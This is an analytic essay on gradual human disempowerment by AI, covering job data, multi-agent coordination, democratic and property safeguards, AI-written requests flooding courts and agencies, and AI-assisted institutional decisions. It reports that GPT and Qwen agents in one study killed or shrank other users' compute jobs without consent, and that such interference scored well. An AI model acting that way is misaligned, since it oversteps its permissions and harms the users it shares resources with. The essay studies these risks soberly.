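American warships arrived in 1853. To repel the threat of Western colonisation, Japan took up firearms again and adopted Western customs and institutions that its elite had opposed. The restriction on firearms had held among Japanese lords, but it failed because they now faced foreign competitors it did not bind.

The same table applies to countries. If a country that produces half the world's output forbids replacing people, while the rest of the world allows it and grows 5 per cent a year faster, the country's share falls to about 8 per cent after fifty years. Its people need not be poor, and they might think the trade-off worthwhile, but they would have less influence over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with restrictions on AI, which most disadvantage those who adopt them alone, and conclude that countries would need to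 coordinate.

### What the job figures show so far

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to an effect less visible than the mass lay-offs one would expect if AI were already replacing people on a large scale. It seems to fall mostly on young workers, who have trouble getting a first job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The change came mainly through numbers employed and much less through pay. It was concentrated in occupations where AI does the task itself instead of helping a person do it. (Irwin and colleagues cite the result as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, which is a different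 thing.)

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports for the Cleveland Fed that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, again especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster than before.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found much less. They studied US graduates in the summer of 2026 because it might be the first year with enough AI use at work to affect employment noticeably. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase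 either. They found some evidence that unemployment rose with the ease of remote work in an occupation, which might indicate a cause other than AI, although the ADP result holds when such occupations are excluded.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Recent graduates work in many occupations, so an average across all of them could easily hide a decline in a few. Total unemployment was also low, at 4.2 per cent in September according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

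Counts of people who lost their jobs to AI are harder to use. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 lay-offs attributed to AI since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month in an economy that ordinarily sheds more than a million workers a month. The attribution is also doubtful, because a company may rather blame AI than admit to weak sales. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 per cent said AI had helped them to a promotion. But such a survey would miss most of what Kaymak describes, because nobody can report losing a job that an employer never advertised.

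The figures moderately support the claim that AI has begun to replace people in certain jobs, mainly in junior positions, but they give almost no support to the claim that firms that keep people fall behind their competitors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks to each firm so that one company's bad year does not distort the result. This suits their purpose, but it also removes the differences between firms that would reveal selection against such firms. A test for selection would follow firms that keep people and similar firms that don't over several years, and compare which gain customers.

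Labour's share of all income is the most direct measure of the economy's need for people. These studies measure jobs and pay for particular groups, and either could fall among 22-year-olds while labour's overall share stayed steady. A large and lasting fall in that share from about 60 per cent would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than any result so far.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

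People replaced by AI might still keep their influence by proxy if everyone had a capable AI agent that worked faithfully for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well such agents get on when their users need the same scarce resource.

The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. In the third, each user had their own agent, but the agents could not message each other. The models could handle each request on its own, so a poor result would come from bad coordination rather than from the difficulty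 of the task.

Separate agents did worse for the group than a coordinator in every setting. With the computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7 per cent of the best possible value without messages and 30 per cent when they could talk, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where the team achieved 81 per cent and the coordinator 92 per cent. In the shared orders and bookings, where one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

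The failures came mostly from inaction and missed messages rather than greed. As teams in the computing budget scenario grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the shared orders, users' agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it committed. GPT and Qwen agents also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so rewarding good group scores may not train it away.

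Simple changes to the rules helped a great deal. At the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. In the shared orders, a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of runs that had failed, compared with 45.5 per cent for retrying. No single remedy worked everywhere, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have nobody to impose one.

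The experiment does not show that competing interests caused the gap. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents with a common goal also did much worse together than one agent with the same total workload. Paliskara and colleagues also didn't test human teams, which might have fought over the computing budget too. For the disempowerment argument, their result matters mostly as a warning about personal agents as a remedy. Such agents don't guarantee a society that works for the people they serve, and an organisation that sees a coordinator score twice as high has a reason to put one system in charge of everybody.

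### Can democracies manage it?

Goldstein and Salib think that the hypothesis leaves out how liberal societies respond to trouble. In their view, if AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand redistribution rather than starve, and elected governments would provide it through taxes and transfers. People would then still have money to spend and would remain the main customers, so businesses would keep producing what people want even if AI did nearly all the work.

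Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that redistribution could replace wages. They accept that it could, but people's economic influence would then depend on the state just as the state came to need them less. Employers pay wages to get work done, while a government pays transfers only as long as it chooses to or has to. If it no longer wanted to pay, the transfers would continue only if voters could still force it to.

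Goldstein and Salib's answer draws on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by whose support they need to stay in office. In a democracy, they need the support of a large part of the population. Even if a single company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib argue, voters could elect someone to expropriate or heavily regulate it. They accept that this would slow growth but expect it to be stable within a democracy. They may well be right, but the approach still faces the Tokugawa problem between countries, because a democracy that slows its AI economy to keep its citizens in charge may lose ground to a state that does neither.

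The answer also assumes that elections continue to bind the people in power. Goldstein and Salib discuss Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy because they fear revolt and need a credible way to promise redistribution. If the risk of revolt fell to zero, elites would lose that reason to accept democracy. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems with goals of their own might not side with leaders. I would not rely much on either reply, since both describe a world with serious new dangers. A better defence of their view is that institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them, as Norway's did.

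#### Owners who do not work

People might also keep control through property. Goldstein and Salib fairly object that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who will own the AI. Politics would be very different depending on whether a government owns one dominant system, a few companies compete fiercely, or millions of citizens own cheap models. If taxes and transfers spread ownership widely, the state would depend for its revenue on many owners, who could withhold it just as workers can strike.

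This seems the weakest step in their case. A government cannot easily take a striking worker's willingness to work, but it can seize a data centre, which will then work as well as it did the day before. So owners depend on the law, and on the officials who enforce it, in a way that workers don't. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital may not keep people in control. An owner who cannot follow what the AI managers are doing can collect dividends for a long time without directing anything.

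#### People may stay useful

Goldstein and Salib's economic objection is to the claim that the need for people will shrink. Even if AI is better at every task, there may not be enough of it to do everything. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $1,000 designing drugs or do ten hours of a bookkeeper's work. Using it for bookkeeping gives up $100 for each hour of bookkeeping done, so a human bookkeeper can charge up to $100 an hour. In this example, more valuable AI means higher wages. But if computing became so plentiful that an hour of it earned only $5 in its next-best use, the most a bookkeeper could charge would fall to 50 cents an hour. Wages could also fall if AI and people needed the same scarce land or energy.

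Nobody knows which of these will hold. Good wages would prevent absolute disempowerment, but they would not fully restore bargaining power. If people earned well while producing 2 per cent of the economy's output, a general strike would reduce that output by about 2 per cent.

#### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight, and may do so before a threat arrives. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey work best while somebody still needs the people who take part, so resistance is more likely to change the outcome if it begins early. Slow damage is also easy to overlook, as the 2.6 per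 cent after twenty years suggests.

### What the argument needs

The full conclusion requires several conditions to hold together. For each one, an analyst can write down beforehand what would count against it.

| Condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| AI can replace people in nearly all valuable work, including supervision | Employers go on paying people for work that AI could do, without any law that makes them |
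| Replacing people brings a lasting net advantage | Firms that keep people hold their market share for years |
| No rule binds all the relevant competitors | A law or treaty removes the advantage and rivals cannot get round it |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Governments respond well to groups whose work and taxes they don't need |
| Nothing else replaces the leverage of work | Voters or small owners keep winning disputes with governments and large firms |

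If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being true and all were independent, the conclusion would have a chance of about 33 per cent. They are probably not independent, since fierce competition would make several of them more likely at once. In the extreme case, where the conditions are either all true or all false, the chance would be 80 per cent. Both figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on how the conditions are correlated, which people who list the premises one by one tend to overlook.

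Analysts can study the condition about need without waiting for better AI. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments court them, which suggests that voters can have considerable influence without supplying labour. But pensioners live among workers who include their children, expect to grow old themselves, and still staff the tax office and the police. If almost everyone were in the pensioners' position, there would be few such workers to rely on.

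## Analysing the flow of requests into institutions

Flooding occurs when AI makes requests or submissions so easy to write that an institution receives more than it can handle. This can happen within months, whereas competition may take decades to change an institution. Flooding is harder to respond to than fraud because it can happen even when every sender is honest and many of them are right.

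### Friction as a filter and as a signal

The effort of filing a request limits how many people file one. Suppose someone has a one-in-four chance of winning €300 by challenging a decision about their benefits, so a challenge is worth €75 on average. If writing it takes six hours and they value an hour at €15, their time is worth €90 and they don't file. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, their time is worth €15 and they file, although the merit of their claim has not changed.

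Filing used to make sense only for people with at least a 30 per cent chance of winning, but at the new, lower cost a 5 per cent chance is enough. The office will therefore receive more winning claims and probably many more losing ones, so its success rate will fall. More people will still get money they were owed, so the falling rate does not prove that AI produces junk.

Friction was never a precise filter either. Reading official documents for six hours is much harder for someone who reads the language badly than for a retired lawyer. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, list three kinds of burden that AI can reduce: learning the rules, complying with them, and the emotional strain of dealing with officials. They add that some governments knowingly keep these burdens high to hold down the number of claims.

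Friction also signals need or seriousness, but only while people who care a lot are more willing to make the effort than people who care a little. AI largely removes that difference. As with public comments, friction's two functions, limiting the number of requests and signalling need, can fail separately. A grant programme open to ten towns might still get ten applications but no longer be able to tell which towns are keen. An office with a tick-box form might get twice as many requests but lose no signal, because a completed form was never evidence of much effort.

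Urgent applications to Germany's social courts, which settle disputes about benefits, are vulnerable to both failures. A judge can order a provisional payment if the claim is probably justified and the applicant makes a credible case that the matter cannot wait. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025*, one such court's annual press report, describes AI-written applications that are often extremely long and sometimes rely on invented rulings. Judges have to search them for the central legal point. The court also recognises that people use AI because it helps them overcome language barriers and a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law, according to a Bundestag paper.

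AI can also filter out requests before they reach an institution. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, that found AI was more likely to lead unhappy clients not to complain than to complain. Wider use of chatbots therefore may not always mean more requests.

### The search for flooding across governments

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax and freedom of information. They define flooding as occurring when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. They call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding, and a rise in their length or complexity qualitative flooding.

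A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. After a first human check, 2,210 went through repeated rounds in which one model call improved the record and another criticised it. A human reviewer then made the final decision on each. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or reputable third party attributing the change to AI. Eighty-four potential cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria.

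The volume of requests rose in 50 of the cases and their complexity in 76, with both rising in 42. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, more than any other area. In 87 per cent of cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text easily, and they usually handled the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Most users acted in good faith, but some did not, such as people in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

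Schmitz and colleagues decline to say how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Their search recorded only positive cases, so 84 out of 2,288 is not the rate of flooding. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began to rise before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Requiring a public attribution probably excludes many real cases and may admit some false ones.

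They do argue that any other explanation would have to account for independent mistakes by many officials and observers in different countries. But the mistakes need not be independent, which weakens the argument. Officials read the same news, and an overstretched office may prefer to blame a new technology rather than its own errors. Every case includes an attribution to AI because the criteria required one. The dataset is good evidence that AI-written text now reaches many kinds of office, since judges can see the invented rulings for themselves. It is much weaker evidence of how many requests would never have arrived without AI.

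#### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues propose a risk matrix of 13 factors to help governments assess a service. Some factors affect how likely flooding is, and others affect how much harm it would do.

| Part of the matrix | What raises the risk |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Agents become more capable and more people can use them; the service's interface is easy for agents to use; a request used to take a lot of effort; a successful request brings a large benefit |
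| Severity | The service has little spare capacity; budgets and entitlements are rigid; the law requires officials to process every request; the budget assumes that many eligible people won't claim; each success is costly |

They built the matrix from theory, earlier surges and their own data, and have not tested whether it predicts flooding. They judge that near-term risk is highest for services that can pay people well but whose complicated procedures have kept demand down, such as courts and tax offices. A voluntary tax return fits this description, because it takes effort and may bring a refund. But if each person can file only one return a year, there is a limit to how many extra returns agents can generate.

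So far, they consider the strain moderate and smaller than the strain from some earlier mass comment campaigns.

### What rising numbers can and cannot show

Analysts need to check whether a series counts incoming complaints or decisions. England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints about social landlords, made about 5,000 decisions in 2022–23, according to PHSO's *demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, and 7,082 in 2024–25, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*. An office can decide more cases because it has hired more investigators, so these figures measure its output at least as much as the demand on it.

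Other causes also look more important over a longer period. According to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*, the ombudsman investigated 1,111 complaints in the year to March 2020 and 6,380 in the year to March 2025, with repairs the biggest driver. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) linked the surge to failings in social housing. It upheld 71 per cent of complaints in 2024–25, which suggests that frivolous complaints did not cause the surge. AI may still have contributed by helping tenants with damp flats write justified complaints.

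For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad rise in complaints. Rosenbaum thinks it would be surprising if AI had played no part, but calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. But one of the sharpest jumps occurred because the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for a while in 2023, and people rushed to complain when it returned.

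#### Credit-repair firms as a rival explanation

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus in the United States. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026 and attributes this to ordinary people's use of AI. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that AI use caused the rise.

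Credit-repair firms are an obvious alternative. They charge people to dispute negative entries on credit reports, and complaining to the CFPB is one way to pressure a credit bureau. A firm can send the same template for thousands of clients without any AI. Schmitz and colleagues describe companies that have long handled claims for delayed flights and personal injuries this way.

If complaints rose from 100 to 500, AI could account for the whole rise only if 400 of the 500, or 80 per cent, would not have arrived without it. A US study that Rosenbaum cites found signs of AI-written text in 18 per cent of CFPB complaints. At that share, 410 of the 500 would show no sign of AI, about four times the original number. However, the study is older than the latest complaint figures, and people may edit AI drafts until nobody can recognise them as AI-written, so the share today could be much higher.

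The analyst needs to know how many complaints would have arrived without AI. Finding AI-written text would not show this either, because a credit-repair firm may use AI to vary its templates, and someone who would have complained anyway may use it to save time. The following patterns would help to estimate this number.

| Possible main cause | Patterns that would support it |
|---|---|
| People write their own complaints with AI | Complaints rise across most products, including those where no firm earns a fee; texts become longer and more varied |
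| Credit-repair firms file in bulk | The rise is concentrated in credit reporting; many complaints share wording, timing or a device |
| Companies treat customers worse | The rise follows particular companies or events; complaints by telephone and post rise too; regulators uphold at least as large a share as before |

Comparing groups within a single service can further narrow the possible causes. According to Futurism, a study of US federal courts found that the share of lawsuits filed by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025. The share is more informative than the number of such lawsuits, because a recession or a new law would probably bring in more people with lawyers as well. But the share could also rise for reasons that affect only one group, such as higher lawyers' fees. The evidence that AI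 is the cause would be stronger if demand rose at a service that accepts free text online but not at a similar one that requires an appointment.

#### Germany's social courts

Officials blame AI most openly in Germany, where some social courts attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to it, according to Schmitz and colleagues. At Duisburg's social court, urgent applications rose 53 per cent, from 705 to 1,080, with most of the growth in the second half of the year. Many came from people without lawyers. The court attributes the jump largely to AI, but 2024 had been its quietest year for urgent applications since at least 2021, and the rise from 2021 is 25 per cent. The court's new cases of all kinds rose 13 per cent to 10,850, well below the 13,343 of 2016. Suits across North Rhine-Westphalia similarly fell from 89,384 in 2018 to 60,671 in 2024 before recovering to 66,308, according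 to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

The rise accelerated in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites figures from welfare and lawyers' groups for January to July. Compared with the same months of 2025, urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic benefits, rose by 125 per cent, and ordinary suits rose by 19 per cent. The groups attribute this to harsher decisions by jobcentres. Harsher decisions could also explain why urgent cases rose much faster, because someone whose payments have stopped cannot wait a year for a judgment.

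Success rates offer a partial test. In Saxony, claimants won 26.3 per cent of the suits that courts decided in 2022, 23.4 per cent in 2024 and 21.2 per cent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Cheaper filing should lower the rate, as in the €300 example, whereas more mistakes by officials should raise it. But a stricter law, correctly applied, could also lower it, and the rate leaves out 1,403 suits in 2025 in which the authorities gave way before a ruling. Comparing applicants with and without lawyers would help more, since harsher decisions should affect both groups.

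### Why strain appears suddenly

Suppose one official can handle 100 cases a day on average, and cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

days, as long as arrivals stay below capacity.

| Arrivals per day | Average time per case | Average number of cases in the office |
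|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a day |

Going from 80 to 95 arrivals adds 19 per cent to demand but quadruples the time a case takes. Cases arrive in bunches, and the official needs slack to clear one bunch before the next. At 80 arrivals, the backlog from a busy morning is usually cleared by the afternoon. At 95, another bunch often arrives before the official has cleared the last one, and at 110 the office never catches up. An official who watches only waiting times will therefore see little change for years and then what looks like a sudden crisis. People could easily blame whatever changed last, even if it added only a few cases to a load that other causes had already raised.

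Longer submissions can have the same effect even if the number of cases stays the same. If each of the 80 daily cases takes 20 per cent longer to read, capacity falls from 100 to about 83, and the average time rises from 0.05 to 0.3 days. If each takes 25 per cent longer, the office has no slack. Backlogs also clear slowly. At the original capacity of 100, fifty days of 110 arrivals a day create a backlog of 500 cases. If arrivals then fall to 95 a day, clearing it takes about another 100 days.

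The Duisburg court's backlog shrank in 2024 and grew in 2025. In 2024 the court received 306 new cases per full-time judge and completed 360. In 2025 it received 369 and completed 353, nearly as many as the year before. The total number of new cases rose by only 13 per cent, but the court had fewer judges, so new cases per judge rose by 21 per cent. The average length of a suit still fell, from 14.8 to 13.65 months. That average covers only finished suits, so it cannot reflect how long the newest ones will wait, and the gap between new and completed cases gives an earlier warning of longer waits.

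Real offices differ from the model in ways that soften the result. Staff work overtime, managers move them to the longest queues, and applicants give up. The *Making a complaint* page of the UK's Public Service Ombudsman reports waits of up to eight months and a 31 per cent rise in complaints that need further investigation. Waits that long deter people much as paperwork once did, but they most deter those who need an answer quickly.

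### Responses and who bears their cost

An office under strain can discourage requests or handle more of them. Governments responded explicitly in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect added friction to stop most flooding, because it worked in earlier surges and is quick to introduce, but they did not measure whether any response succeeded.

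| Response | Works best against | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Large numbers of weak claims | People with little money, including those with good claims |
| Quotas | A few very heavy users | Honest people who have many requests |
| Identity checks | False names and people who evade quotas | People without documents or digital skills |
| Automated triage | Routine or repetitive requests | People whose unusual cases the software misreads |
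| Simpler procedures | Confusion, errors and needless length | Taxpayers, who pay for redesign before it saves anything |

#### Fees

taz reports that Germany's state justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". In the €300 example, a €75 fee would bring the cost of filing back to €90 and restore the old threshold of a 30 per cent chance of winning. A well-paid employee would hardly notice the fee, but someone whose benefits have just stopped may not have €75, however good their case. Refunding the fee to people who win would help only those who could pay it in the first place. A fee per case would do little to shorten pleadings. Saxony's justice minister, who is also considering a fee, has complained that some run to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

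#### Quotas and arXiv's cap

A quota is easiest to justify when one person causes the problem. *Mein Justizpostfach* (beck-aktuell, 2026) describes how a court in Berlin restricted a man who had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's secure mailbox, about 800 a day. The restriction did not burden anyone else. But a quota of two requests per person would not reduce the load if 100,000 people sent one request each.

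arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, faced a problem between these extremes. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, which rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people well above it. AI has made that limit unclear. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore allowed each submitter two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

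In the year before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop (Gault, 2026). The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault's outlet that a fairly small proportion of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks.

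Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. This was 4 per cent more than in September, but only 1 per cent more per day because October is longer. If growth had continued at its average pace since 2024, the October total would have been about 41,500. The cap clearly did not reverse the rise, but nobody knows what the total would have been without it.

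A cap on heavy users may only slightly reduce the total number of submissions. If 1,000 people had each been sending five papers a month, limiting them to two would have removed at most 3,000 of some 40,000 submissions. The cap might still have saved moderators a lot of time if those papers were among the worst, so moderators' hours and the delay to acceptable papers would be better measures of success than the monthly total.

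The rule also affects researchers unevenly. It applies to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) points out. A productive researcher who works alone has no co-author to share the submissions with.

#### Identity checks and triage

Enforcing a quota requires a way to tell when the same person applies again, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems. These systems can also fill in details the government already holds, which may make honest applications easier. They would not reduce a surge of AI-written claims from real people who each send one in their own name.

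The UK's ombudsman for property complaints does not make people declare their use of AI, because it believes legitimate complaints should not face unnecessary barriers. It uses AI itself to manage complaints, which are more than 50 per cent above the previous year's level, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. Such tools can group duplicates or find the relevant evidence in a long file. However, if they sort by clarity or polish, they will favour people who write with AI over those who don't. Using AI to decide cases raises further problems.

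#### Simpler procedures

Simplifying a procedure can attract more requests and still shorten the wait. If a clearer form raised arrivals in the example from 80 to 110 a day but cut the work on each case by a quarter, capacity would rise to 133 a day and a case would take 0.04 days, slightly less than before. The German judges' association NRV (2026) proposes something similar for social courts, an assisted online service that would guide applicants through filing. Redesign usually takes years, though, so an office that waits until it is overwhelmed will probably have to use fees or quotas first.

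Institutions could prevent some requests by making fewer errors. Sell reports that people lodged about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025, and that between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least partly. Mistakes or omissions by the administration were decisive in 51 per cent of those successes. If these proportions hold for all the objections lodged that year, between 64,000 and 85,000 arose from avoidable jobcentre errors.

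## Analysing decisions made with AI inside institutions

An office with more cases than its staff can handle may use AI to help decide them, and a firm may feel it has to do the same if its rivals already do. A caseworker still signs each letter, but the software first processes the file and suggests an answer, and the caseworker has four minutes for the case instead of forty. This can change an institution in four ways, and each needs its own remedy.

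Staff who rely on an AI system can lose the skill to check its decisions. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 cases a year, and its caseworkers get 600 wrong when they work alone. The office buys a system that gets 400 wrong. Its experienced caseworkers catch 300 of these errors, so 100 get through. Ten years later, most caseworkers have never decided a case alone, and they catch only 100 of the 400. The annual figures still look good, because 300 errors is half the original number. Then the law changes, and the system gets 2,000 cases wrong. The original caseworkers would still have caught three-quarters of these errors and let 500 through, but their successors catch only a quarter and let 1,500 through. The office could have discovered the problem years earlier, but only by testing its staff without the system.

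The reasons given for a decision can also become hard to audit. A refusal letter may cite a missed appointment that had no effect on the AI system's recommendation. A language model can write a fluent justification for either outcome, so a well-argued letter is no longer much evidence that anyone weighed the case.

A measurable goal can crowd out the others. Managers can easily count the cases closed each day, but not the times an official reading a file noticed that a rule was producing absurd results. A newsroom that uses AI to turn press releases into articles can likewise count the articles, but not the calls nobody made to ask what a release left out.

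Finally, the developer of the model can end up setting norms that officials used to set, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call normative centralisation. For example, a law may require claimants to make a "reasonable effort" to find work. Caseworkers used to decide whether a parent who turns down a night shift meets that standard, and a minister or court could correct their decisions. If a model decides instead, an update may change its answer without the ministry noticing.

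These effects can occur separately. Caseworkers' skills could still fade even if the system's decisions were perfectly explained, and highly skilled staff could still be applying a developer's idea of reasonable effort.

### Does AI itself do the damage?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the design of current AI systems makes them "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as law or medicine. People maintain these norms and roles by explaining rules, arguing about them and teaching newcomers. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI encourages people to do less of this, even when they use it as its designers intended.

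They first argue that AI erodes expertise. Staff get less practice and pass on less of what they know when its answers are right, and somebody has to find and repair its mistakes. They also argue that AI short-circuits decisions. If software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, a patient may learn only that care now costs more, and nobody has to defend the rule behind the refusal. Automation also removes people who might object. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who defied orders by not passing on a false warning of American missiles, caused by a system error. Finally, they argue that AI isolates people, because staff who deal with software instead of each other lose the disagreements and common purpose that help an institution adapt.

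Analysts can separate claims about AI itself from claims about careless adoption by asking which would still hold if an institution adopted AI carefully. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's standard for careful adoption, quoted by Hartzog and Silbey, requires that identifiable people remain accountable, that staff can verify that the system works, and that offices keep AI out of tasks where it would damage their legitimacy or stewardship.

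The claim about expertise is partly right, since people who delegate a task to anyone or anything get less practice at it. But the argument that AI does harm whether it is right or wrong would apply equally to pocket calculators. Losing a skill matters when the institution still needs it, especially for checking the AI's work, and an office can preserve the skill by having staff decide some cases unaided. The related claim that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas is no longer true of the models of 2026.

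Hartzog and Silbey give two examples of opaque decisions. In one, the tax authority demands $100,000 because its AI system found unpaid tax, but nobody can explain how the system found it. This is careless adoption, since the authority could use AI to find suspicious returns and then show the taxpayer an ordinary calculation. In the other, a judge sets a prison sentence because a system has balanced deterrence, rehabilitation and other aims in a way nobody can know. This is closer to a problem with AI itself, because no simple calculation could replace the judge's own reasons. A careful court would not use the system to decide the sentence.

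The point about Petrov applies whenever adopting AI removes people who could refuse, however good the software is. The evidence on isolation is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. They also cite a study in which 42 per cent of workers who received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves, trusted the colleague responsible less. The survey measured a feeling, which schools could perhaps change by using AI differently, and workslop is by definition careless work.

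Hartzog and Silbey have a good reply, which is that careful adoption won't last because people under pressure to save money or finish quickly take shortcuts and weaken the rules meant to stop them. If so, carelessness is a predictable result of adopting AI. But this prediction depends on incentives, which differ between institutions. A newspaper that is losing advertisers has more reason to drop its fact-checkers than a well-funded court has to drop its clerks. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes a version of the closing warning that blames "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment", which is easier to defend than blaming the technology itself.

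#### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey's argument lacks a baseline. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract of his response, which says that they seem to compare institutions using AI with institutions as they ought to be. Real courts are slow and expensive, and real universities fall short of free inquiry. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but Perlman wants them to consider when AI might improve them.

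Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's point that, for many people who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. Whether AI does help them is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is by a critic who had found little evidence that legal technology helps people, but it discusses a newer draft paper that tentatively suggests AI might.

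Perlman's example concerns people who come before a court, whereas much of Hartzog and Silbey's concern is with judges who use AI to decide cases. A court where judges use AI should be compared with the same court without it, including its errors and delays. Someone whose benefits have stopped may be better off with an adequate ruling next month than with a well-reasoned one in fourteen months. But faster rulings alone would not prove an improvement. In a report on the legal industry, AI as Normal Technology argues that AI could make legal work cheaper without getting clients better results, depending on how institutions respond.

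Horwitz suggests that Perlman is calling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is so catastrophic and irreversible that it justifies precaution. Precaution makes most sense for what an institution could not rebuild. A court can cancel a software contract within months, but once everyone who could do a job unaided has retired, training replacements may take a generation. This is a stronger argument for protecting the skill than for rejecting every use of the tool.

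### A tax system that adjusts itself

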